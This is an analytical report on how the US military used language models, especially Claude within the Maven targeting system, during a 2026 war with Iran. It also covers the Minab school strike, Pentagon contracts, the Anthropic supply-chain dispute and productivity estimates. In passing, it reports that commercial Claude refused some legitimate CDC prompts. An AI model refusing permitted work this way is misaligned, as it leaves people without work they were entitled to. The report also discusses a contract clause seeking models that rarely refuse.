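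The more detailed accounts rest largely on anonymous sources. The Washington Post's account is the most important. Three people familiar with Maven told the paper that it was helping to find and prioritize targets in real time, with Claude embedded in it, according to the text in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Two of the paper's sources said that while planners prepared for a possible strike, Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The blogger Reece (2026) quotes that passage. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", as quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*

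The New York Times (2026) reported a smaller role for Claude, saying it "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two newspapers may be describing the same process. If Claude marks a building as a point of interest and an officer agrees, one person might say that Claude suggested a target and another that the officer created it. The Post's sources were also describing Maven as a whole, including Claude, so their account could be accurate even if other parts of Maven produced most of the suggestions.

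Some later reports gave Claude a larger role than the original sources did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, for example, credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Post's sources spoke of hundreds of suggestions during planning, and 1,000 was the number of targets US forces struck.

### How much of the work did Claude do?

Vincent Carchidi, an analyst at Forecast International, argues that Claude was a significant addition to Maven but not the main driver of US targeting. He relies partly on Joshi's account, in which Claude helps coordinate the other parts of the system. If that account is right, Maven could presumably run without Claude, but its operators would have to do more steps by hand. Carchidi also cites the historian Kevin Baker, who observes that the software for merging data and assessing damage is older than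 language models. Carchidi admits that his picture of Maven's internal structure is somewhat speculative.

The dates support him. Maven was using image recognition to find vehicles in 2019, and RTÉ reports that it was credited with supplying targeting information for strikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024. Anthropic and Palantir did not announce their partnership until November 2024.

The tasks also suggest a limited role for the model. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, lists the tasks in the targeting cycle for which Maven has tools, many of which use AI. It does not say which technology performs each task, so the right-hand column below is an inference from what each technology does well.

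| Task in the targeting cycle | Technology that probably does most of the work |
|---|---|
| Merging data and intelligence | Data integration, with a language model for written reports |
| Spotting, identifying and tracking objects and people | Image recognition |
| Creating, testing and ranking plans of attack | Planning and simulation software, perhaps with a language model to draft and compare options |
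| Displaying intelligence and plans | Mapping software |
| Matching and coordinating units and weapons | Databases and scheduling software |
| Estimating collateral damage | Models of blast and weapon effects |
| Assessing damage after a strike | Image recognition, with a language model for written reports |

If this is roughly right, a language model could help with several of the seven tasks but would rarely be the main tool. It may be better suited to a further task, evaluating the legal grounds for a strike, which means applying written rules to written evidence. Maven uses automated reasoning for this, according to a Guardian report cited in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, but it is unclear from the report whether Claude does it.

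Some of the gain may have come from reorganizing staffs. Stanley said that after his office delivers the software, military units "reconstruct" their existing process. If an intelligence officer used to email a target file to a planner who opened it the next morning, having both work on the same screen would save a night without any need for AI. Carchidi likewise argues that commentators have focused on the models' abilities and neglected the organizations that use them.

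RUSI's view of what was new in Iran also fits this broader explanation. Its researchers point to the scale and pace of the joint US and Israeli operations. The United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history, and they say wide adoption of AI "seemingly" made it possible. They credit a collection of systems, most of which are not language models.

Some evidence also suggests that Claude mattered a good deal. The Post's sources said that most parts of the military used Maven with Claude every day. According to The Decoder's summary, the Post also reported that commanders depended on the system so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic ordered the military to stop. This suggests that staff found the combined system useful. It is weaker evidence of Claude's own contribution, because organizations also struggle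 to replace mediocre software once they have built their routines around it.

Even if Maven could run without Claude, Claude may still have added a lot. People may be the slowest part of a system that already merges data and recognizes objects, because they have to find the right file, read it and write up the result. If so, a model that lets an officer ask a question in plain English could save more time than a better image detector. Paul Scharre told the Post that AI lets the military prepare targeting packages at "machine speed rather than human speed".

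A fair test would time the same staff on the same tasks with and without the language model. The department's decision to phase out Claude could have allowed such a test, but no such comparison appears to be public, and other companies' models were set to replace Claude.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) reported that some sources close to the program questioned Maven's early impact. They said the department had disclosed little progress in moving from "fragmented deployments" to wide use across the combatant commands. Their doubts were about Maven as a system for connecting the whole military, so they don't contradict the account of the strikes on Iran, but they are a reason to be cautious about Stanley's description of the results as "magic on the battlefield". A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's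 public demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

### From use in combat to a different outcome

Even if Claude saved a lot of time, it would have affected the war only if the time saved led to strikes that would otherwise have come too late or not at all. Suppose US aircraft and missiles could hit at most 350 targets a day, close to the actual average of about 340. If staff could prepare 400 targets a day without the model and 1,000 with it, forces would hit 350 either way. The model would make a difference if planning was the slowest step, or if a target, such as a missile launcher, might move within the hour. The department has not published data showing how often either was true.

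At least in the later stages of the war, other factors seem to have been the limit, including a shortage of targets, and there were also concerns about munitions. On 11 March President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), citing Axios, reports that by July Cooper had told the White House and the Pentagon that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. Stanley said the war had revealed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In September he said that the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but had not yet connected its supply chains well enough for a war lasting months or years.

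The fall in Iran's attacks is a better guide to military effect than the number of targets struck. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90% and its drone attacks by 83% since the start of the war. Language models are only one of several possible causes. Israel was bombing Iran at the same time, and Iran may have been saving some of its missiles. The United States also had far stronger forces than Iran, and it had quickly defeated Iraq's army in 1991 and 2003 without language models.

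We can't compare this campaign with one fought by the same forces without a language model. Success against a weak opponent also doesn't show how the system would perform against a strong one. China could jam Maven's data links or attack its servers, which would make the system less useful. But China could also move its launchers more often and return heavier fire, in which case saving a few minutes might matter more than it did in Iran.

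A count of targets measures activity, and does so inconsistently. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, so counting strikes instead of targets gives a much larger number. A national command bunker and an empty warehouse each count as one target. If commanders start with the highest-priority targets, the last thousand will usually matter less than the first. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

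The war was still undecided in late November. O'Connor reported that Iran, by then led by the son of the supreme leader killed on the first day, was striking US forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told him, however, that the AI systems largely did what their makers had designed them to do, which did not include choosing achievable war aims. Maven may well have given US forces more combat power, in the Army's sense of the destructive force they can apply in a given time, but any gain was not enough to end a war against a much weaker state within nine months.

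### Accuracy and civilian harm

No official assessment of how accurate Maven or Claude was during the war appears to be public. The best-known figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, according to Air Force Times. The software may have improved since. These figures also measure only image recognition, not the errors one would expect from a language model, such as leaving a caveat out of a report summary.

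Early evidence on whether Maven reduced civilian harm is discouraging but limited. Shabibi, writing for the monitoring group Airwars, examined US strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived there and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. But the number of US strikes Maven aided is classified, and the rise could also have come from more strikes or looser rules. This evidence, too, is about image recognition rather than language models.

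The worst known error of the Iran war came on its first day, when missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out this strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (Geo News, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

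Old data was central to the error. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and satellite images show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times reported that an intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019, but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The database continued to list the site as military. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's summary of that report. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

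Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was the likelier explanation. Such errors happened before language models existed. In 1999, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of old maps and poor intelligence work. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had included the Minab site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's investigation, which drew on people involved in the military's internal review. These people also said that Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site.

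These accounts are compatible. The mistake began when people failed to update a database, and a faster process then gave officers less time to notice it. In EconoTimes' summary, Bloomberg attributes the recommendation to Maven and does not single out Claude, so the strike can't be counted as a known failure of a language model. A language model with access to the analyst's 2019 note might have helped prevent the strike.

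Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use, but it still can't correct the official databases. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by late November. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries can't say whether their tools are "making things better or worse" unless they assess the effects of operations involving AI.

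## What do contracts and official records say the models are for?

Contracts and official records describe language models as tools for both office work and warfighting, but they don't give the share of use for each. Contracts are still evidence of what the Department of Defense wanted from the models, while user counts only measure how many people logged in.

### One agreement, two descriptions

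On 16 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense and OpenAI announced the same agreement in different words. The department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) states that OpenAI will develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means running the institution. OpenAI (2025) did not use the word "warfighting" in its announcement. It wrote that the work would show how AI could transform the department's "administrative operations", and gave as examples health care for service members and their families, data on programs and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense".

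Both sides had reasons to choose their words carefully. The department has to justify its spending by what it does for the armed forces, while OpenAI had customers and employees who might object to military work. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) quotes an OpenAI official as saying that the company's policies "prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". That rule would still have allowed much intelligence and planning work. OpenAI's examples also stretch the word "administrative", since they include network defense, which is operational support if the network carries orders to forces in the field.

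An official at the CDAO, which signed the agreement, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to "prototype agentic workflows", which the article described as AI assistants that complete mundane tasks. Such tasks can still support a war, and the same article reported that the Army had already used generative AI to turn presidential orders for military aid into entries in its tracking system, listing exactly which equipment to send to Ukraine.

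Four weeks later the department announced matching agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. In *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025), Doug Matty, head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, said that AI would support tasks "in our warfighting domain as well as intelligence, business, and enterprise information systems". The announcement added that the department was already offering commercial models in its existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System. The department was therefore offering models for operations at least five months before it opened its office chatbot, GenAI.mil.

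Anthropic was vaguer about its agreement. It said it would identify where AI could help the department most and build prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data.

### What the contract papers list

The contracts are better evidence than press releases, which are short and written to please. In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the news site had sued to obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents cover the 2025 agreements with all four companies and some later amendments.

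Under the agreements, the companies build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from "warfighting" and automated decision-making to logistics and military intelligence. All four contracts also include a passage about refining the models for problems in areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", none of which is office work.

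Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that under the terms, engineers are helping to build AI "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The clauses the article quotes support a weaker conclusion. They commit the companies to working on military problems, some closely related to weapons, but none requires them to build a targeting tool. The term "autonomous systems" could mean armed drones or self-driving trucks.

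The department bought a surprising amount of advice. The companies may receive test data and briefings on the department's "operational missions and threats", and in return they comment on its AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of coming models. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. This advice fits none of the three classes of use, because it is meant to help the department decide what to use the models for. But the briefings on threats suggest that the companies' role goes beyond supplying software for administrative tasks such as travel claims.

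The later papers would reveal more about actual products, but they are the most heavily redacted. As the projects went on, the government and the companies added new deliverables, and the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. One amendment, dated 27 February 2026, covers OpenAI's move onto classified networks. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The government redacted an entire section called "System Oversight". The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies, so outsiders cannot yet compare their terms.

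### A disputed clause about refusals

A version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, whose status is in dispute, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they rarely turn down a request. A separate paper, signed on 6 February 2026, records that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that when its reporter asked about the clause, a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days after that he said the document was not the final version. OpenAI said the department had proposed the wording and the company had rejected it. The final version was still not public when The Intercept published the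 article. The February amendment for classified networks has a section with the same heading as the clause, but the section's text is entirely redacted.

According to OpenAI, the department asked for fewer refusals in the clause, but the company turned it down. The request suggests that the department wanted the models for sensitive work of some kind, possibly combat, since a chatbot that doesn't refuse to write a performance review may well refuse to rank targets for an airstrike. But refusals can also get in the way of civilian work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem.

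### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The department's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of what the two sides care about than a word like "warfighting" in an announcement, because the dispute hurt both of them and the word is easy to put in. The fullest public account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August.

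According to the order, the dispute began in the fall of 2025 over the office portal, GenAI.mil. During talks about how to put Claude on it, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The Intercept reports that the break came later, in talks about classified networks. The negotiations went on for months and may have covered both.

Anthropic's terms for the department were already fairly permissive, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to give up most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic was thus not trying to limit Claude to administrative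 work. Even software that suggests targets to an officer would probably not count as autonomous warfare.

In his January strategy memo, Hegseth had ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" wording. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the wording. If the company refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to keep hostile actors from sabotaging military systems. He said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

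Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The department soon reached follow-up agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for its classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement prohibits using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept interprets the wording as allowing anything the government considers legal.

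### Why fight over marginal uses?

If nearly all military use of language models is paperwork, it is odd that a defense secretary and a frontier lab fought so hard over autonomous weapons. One possible explanation is that the department meant to use the models in weapons soon. The passage on "autonomous systems" in the 2025 contracts is consistent with that but is weak evidence of a definite plan.

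Another explanation is that the department cared more about control than about either use. Hegseth said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, similarly objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a "mission-critical" vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. A buyer can reasonably reject a restriction even if it never expects to break it.

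But the argument about control makes most sense if the department expected to depend on the models during operations, when delay is dangerous. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had offered in December to let officials call the company in real time and ask for an exception to the limits. A personnel office could wait for an answer, but the crew of an air defense battery with missiles on the way could not.

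Anger seems to have played a large part in the penalty, so its severity is a poor guide to how much the two uses mattered. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticizing the government. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here", which officials would not normally write to a suspected saboteur.

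Anthropic had its own reasons to fight over rare uses. It can't see the department's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the department has it, so the contract's wording is its only means of control. And even if only one request in a million involved autonomous weapons, a single error could kill people.

The legal outcome is still open. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but the department had also issued a designation under a second law. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority said that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse,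 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to do so.

The two sides in the case agree on some of what Claude was used for. An earlier order by the appeals court, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), says that the department began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations". In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter the model "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and complained that the company's leaders had questioned its use in "our warfighting systems". Michael had a motive to exaggerate the danger, and Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed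 model. But his complaint only makes sense if Claude was in those systems, and Anthropic has never denied that it was.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The order to stop using Claude was also a rough test of how quickly agencies could do without it. Many civilian agencies stopped within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, and the Treasury had stopped using Claude by the end of the following week. Trump's order gave the Department of Defense and similar agencies six months.

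On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been by 1 September. Claude was never on GenAI.mil, so the department didn't need that time to move the portal's office users to another model. The difficult part was largely on classified networks. Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It isn't clear whether he was counting systems, users or something else.

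A slow removal doesn't prove that the work was important, because classified systems need security tests before anyone can change them. Even a tool that formats reports might take months to replace. Michael said that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago". This suggests either that the department dealt with its most important system first or that Palantir had made it easy to swap models.

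Michael also said that "warfighters" on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, so his judgment of the models' quality deserves some caution. But here a senior official said on the record that Maven's users had worked with Claude and now work with its replacements, while most of the reporting on Claude's role in Maven had relied on anonymous sources.

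### Users, money and consequences

GenAI.mil has about 17 or 20 times as many users as Maven, depending on which September count is used. For the two systems to matter equally, the average Maven user's work would have to be worth about 20 times as much as the average GenAI.mil user's. If only half of Maven's users work on operations, and the rest track supplies and budgets, the operational half's work would have to be worth about 40 times as much. That ratio is easy to justify if those people are choosing what to strike, but hard to justify if most of them only read maps.

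The public spending figures are hard to use, though spending should be a better measure. The June 2025 announcement valued OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, but the department committed only $1,999,998, or 1%, at signing. HigherGov, a data service that republishes federal contract records, still listed about $2 million in a record last updated at the end of March 2026. The award's recorded value had grown by only one dollar, although the two sides had by then extended the agreement by a year and moved the work onto classified networks. Those changes must have cost more than that, so the department may be paying through other contracts or through spending that it doesn't publish.

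The department paid for OpenAI's agreement from a single research budget, and the public record doesn't divide the sum between warfighting and enterprise uses, so even a complete spending total would not show how much went to each.

Nobody has published a comparison of these uses by their consequences. The agreements and the quarrel with Anthropic give some indication of what the department values. It put warfighting first in its description of the OpenAI deal, and it gave up its only classified model rather than accept limits on two military uses. In September Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", since falling behind the frontier would leave troops with a worse tool. He would have less reason to worry if the models on classified networks mainly helped people write memos.

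### What outsiders get to see

The public record probably makes military use of the models look more administrative than it is, because officials are more willing to talk about office work. They have repeatedly announced GenAI.mil's user numbers and described how it helps with job descriptions and reports to Congress. The Intercept had to sue to learn what the companies had agreed to build, and the pages it received had the later products blacked out.

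This visibility bias can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that the department has 100 language model projects, of which 70 are administrative and 30 are not, and that it discloses 90% of the administrative projects and 20% of the others. Outsiders then see 63 administrative projects and six others, which makes the administrative share about 91%. A researcher who counted every disclosed project correctly would still overstate the administrative share by about 21 percentage points.

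The calculation also works backwards. The ratio of administrative to other projects in public view equals the true ratio multiplied by how much likelier the department is to disclose an administrative project. In the example, the true ratio is 70 to 30, or about 2.3 to 1. Administrative projects are 4.5 times as likely to become public (90% against 20%), so the visible ratio is 10.5 to 1. A researcher who sees 91% can divide by different guesses about disclosure:

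| How much likelier an administrative project is to become public | True administrative share if outsiders see 91% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 91% |
| 2 times | 84% |
| 4.5 times | 70% |
| 10 times | 51% |
| 20 times | 34% |

Administrative projects remain the majority unless the department is more than about ten times as likely to disclose them as other projects. The claim that most use is administrative can therefore hold despite a fair amount of secrecy, but the claim that nearly all use is administrative can't. The example counts projects. A count of users would be harder to distort, because a system with a million users would be hard to hide.

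Other sources can make combat use look more common than it is. Reporters want stories about targeting, and routine paperwork such as awards packages doesn't get leaked, so newspapers give combat use far more space than its share of prompts would justify. Officials also have a reason to attach the word "warfighting" to ordinary software, because it carries prestige inside the department. A reader who relied on war reporting and contract titles might overestimate combat use as much as someone who relied on the portal's publicity would underestimate it.

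A complete list of projects would remove much of the guesswork. Civilian agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses every year, but the White House's 2025 guidance exempts the Department of Defense. The department could still publish how many projects fall into each of the 15 areas on its 2024 list without naming the projects.

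## Does faster staff work make a force stronger in battle?

Faster staff work can make a force stronger, but only if fighting units were waiting for the result. AI tools have saved military staff a lot of time in some jobs, but hardly anyone has measured how those savings affected a force in battle. The most impressive examples come from software other than language models.

### From the office to the front

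The simplest benefit is more time to train. If a language model saved each service member half an hour of paperwork a day, each would gain about 110 hours over 220 working days. Better-trained troops generally fight better. But a company can't practice an assault in scattered half hours, and it also needs a range, fuel and ammunition.

Paperwork also affects readiness, the share of equipment that is fit to use. Suppose a fighter aircraft flies for 20 days between breakdowns and then spends 10 days in repair, two of them waiting for someone to file the fault report and order a part. On average, 67 of every 100 such aircraft are ready. If software removes the two days of waiting, 71 are ready, and the air force has four more ready aircraft without buying any. The gain disappears if the warehouse has no spare parts, because an earlier order then only waits longer to be filled.

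Faster supply and planning can make a force stronger in battle. A battery that gets its shells a day earlier can keep firing, and a headquarters that plans faster can order a strike before the enemy moves.

A staff of 50 may also be harder to find than one of 500, and it is easier to move. A large headquarters needs many vehicles, tents, generators and radios, which an enemy can spot from the air or locate by their signals. The smaller staff still needs computing power, though. James Mazol, the Pentagon research official, said the department wants containers of secure computing equipment close to the fighting, Harper reported. Such equipment needs electricity and gives off heat, while a staff that relies on distant servers needs a data link that the enemy can jam.

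Military writers call the ratio of fighting troops to supporting troops the "tooth-to-tail" ratio. A force of 1,000 with 300 fighters and 700 supporters has about 2.3 supporters for each fighter. If AI did the work of 70 supporters and all of them became fighters, the force would have 370 fighters, or 23% more. But a payroll clerk can't become a tank gunner without long training, and many of the Pentagon's office workers are civilians. A higher share of fighters doesn't always make a force stronger either, since fighters without enough drivers and mechanics soon run out of fuel and working vehicles.

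### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence that AI can shrink a staff comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters whose units deploy at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, about 20 people in the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Troops in the exercises find, choose and strike practice targets, beginning with simulations and ending with live fire.

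Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), set out to learn how the military had built the software, not to test how well it worked. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She gives no figures for the speed or accuracy of either cell. The 2003 cell was also fighting a real enemy, and satellites and networks improved a great deal over the next 20 years, so AI can't explain the whole hundredfold difference.

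The corps used an early version of the Maven Smart System, which combined image recognition with software for passing requests up the chain of command. Probasco doesn't describe any role for a language model. She thinks building the system was "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". The result is good evidence that a targeting staff can be much smaller, but weak evidence that a language model would shrink it.

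The savings also hadn't spread. More than a year later, Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) noted in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the Army had not yet changed its doctrine or the size of similar staffs elsewhere to reflect the savings. Until it does, people whose work the software can do remain in their old jobs.

Army leaders hope to use the system to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to dismiss. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target.

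### Where the 17% comes from

The Mack Institute's estimate is closer to the question because it is about generative AI. It puts the possible gain in the military's output per working hour at up to 17%, but it is based on studies of civilians rather than measurements of military work. The researchers sorted about 1.9 million active-duty troops and civilian employees into five groups, matched each group with one of these studies, and applied that study's gain to all 2,080 hours in a working year.

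| Type of military work | Civilians in the matching study | Assumed gain | Personnel | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | Call center workers | 14% | 132,000 | 6% |
| Intermediate office work | People doing writing tasks | 40% | 70,000 | 8% |
| Technical roles | Programmers | 55.8% | 26,000 | 4% |
| Field-based operations | Physicians | 6.5% | 825,000 | 16% |
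| Administration and knowledge work | Consultants | 25.1% | 849,000 | 65% |

The last column follows from the institute's numbers, with rounding. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from assuming that 849,000 people would speed up as much as the consultants did. That is doubtful, because the consultants did selected tasks, while a military planner also attends meetings, travels and waits for approvals. If 40% of the planner's hours resemble the tasks in the study, the planner's gain falls from 25% to 10%.

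The figure for field operations, the group closest to combat, has the weakest support. The physicians in the matching study took longer per case on average when they used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, but the institute's researchers assumed that fewer errors would save time in the long run. Without that assumption, the overall estimate drops from 17.2% to 14.4%.

Even a correct estimate would measure only hours. The institute argues that a modest edge in the speed or cost of logistics could change the outcome of a war, which is possible, but its calculation doesn't test that. The institute also advises organizations to plan for a period of lower efficiency while people learn the tools.

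### Results from military logistics

U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, has given the most detailed account of time saved during a war. When the war with Iran began, the command moved data scientists from a separate building onto its operations floor. They had 24 hours to produce a first version of each app and built about 33 apps in two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026).

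One of the tools searched State Department cables and summarized those likely to affect the command, such as reports that a country was restricting flights over its territory. Another reviewed the past day's aircraft movements and cargo. The command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said it could show the commander in about 15 seconds how many flights there had been and how many were late. Preparing that summary used to take four or five people several hours.

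If the tool replaces three hours of daily work for each of five people, it saves 15 hours a day, or about two full-time jobs. The benefit would be larger if the commander learned of a delay in time to send another aircraft. Samuelson didn't give figures for late deliveries before and after the tool was introduced, and only some of the 33 apps are still in use. He was also describing his own command's success.

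Other results come from suppliers or demonstrations:

- C3 AI (2025), a software company, says that its tool saves a US defense agency over 20,000 staff hours a year in managing fuel supplies. That equals about 10 full-time jobs.
- Amazon adapted its delivery-planning software for military airlift. In a demonstration, the new routes needed up to 50% fewer aircraft and cut operating costs by 12%, according to DIU's *Air Logistics Optimization Prototyped for DoD*, an article from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

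The airlift result bears more directly on combat power, because a commander can use a spare aircraft to carry more ammunition. If real operations achieved even half of the 50% maximum saving, a quarter of the aircraft would be free for other loads. But Amazon's product is route-planning software, and the 50% figure is the best case in a demonstration.

A war with China would be a harder test. Military planners use the term "contested logistics" for moving supplies while an enemy is attacking the ships, depots and computer networks involved. *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* (Garvey, Lwin and colleagues, 2026) warns that US forces in a Pacific war can't assume they can reach their own depots safely. *The Glass Backbone* (Buckland, 2026) argues that the Army spent two decades making supply efficient for places where nobody attacked its supply lines, and that this efficiency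 has become a weakness. An AI tool that trims spare stocks and trucks to save money could make that weakness worse.

General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command, hopes to use AI to predict problems and to randomize supply routes so that an enemy can't learn the pattern (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). The Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" in the Pacific (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*). These are reasonable plans rather than results. During the Iran war, Reed's command also depended on physical measures, such as using other airfields and storing fuel in more places (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify*).

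### The limit set by the slower steps

Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, gave his name to a rule about why speeding up one part of a computation helps less than one might expect. The rule applies to any process whose steps follow one another. If a fraction f of the total time goes to one step, and that step becomes s times faster, then:

**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)**

Here 1 − f is the time the other steps take, which doesn't change, and f/s is the time the faster step now takes.

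US forces plan each day's air missions in a 72-hour cycle. Suppose staff work makes up 30% of the cycle, or 21.6 hours, and becomes 40 times faster. The Pentagon claims the same speedup for a report to Congress, from 200 hours to five. The staff work would shrink to about half an hour, but the other 50.4 hours would remain. The whole cycle would take about 51 hours, so it would be only 1.4 times faster.

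| Share of the cycle that is staff work | Staff work 2 times faster | 40 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.41 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 8.16 | 10.00 |

Doubling the speed of tasks that take up 60% of a process's time saves slightly more time than making tasks that take up 30% of it 40 times faster. An official who quotes only a huge speedup for one task therefore leaves out the more important number, the task's share of the total time.

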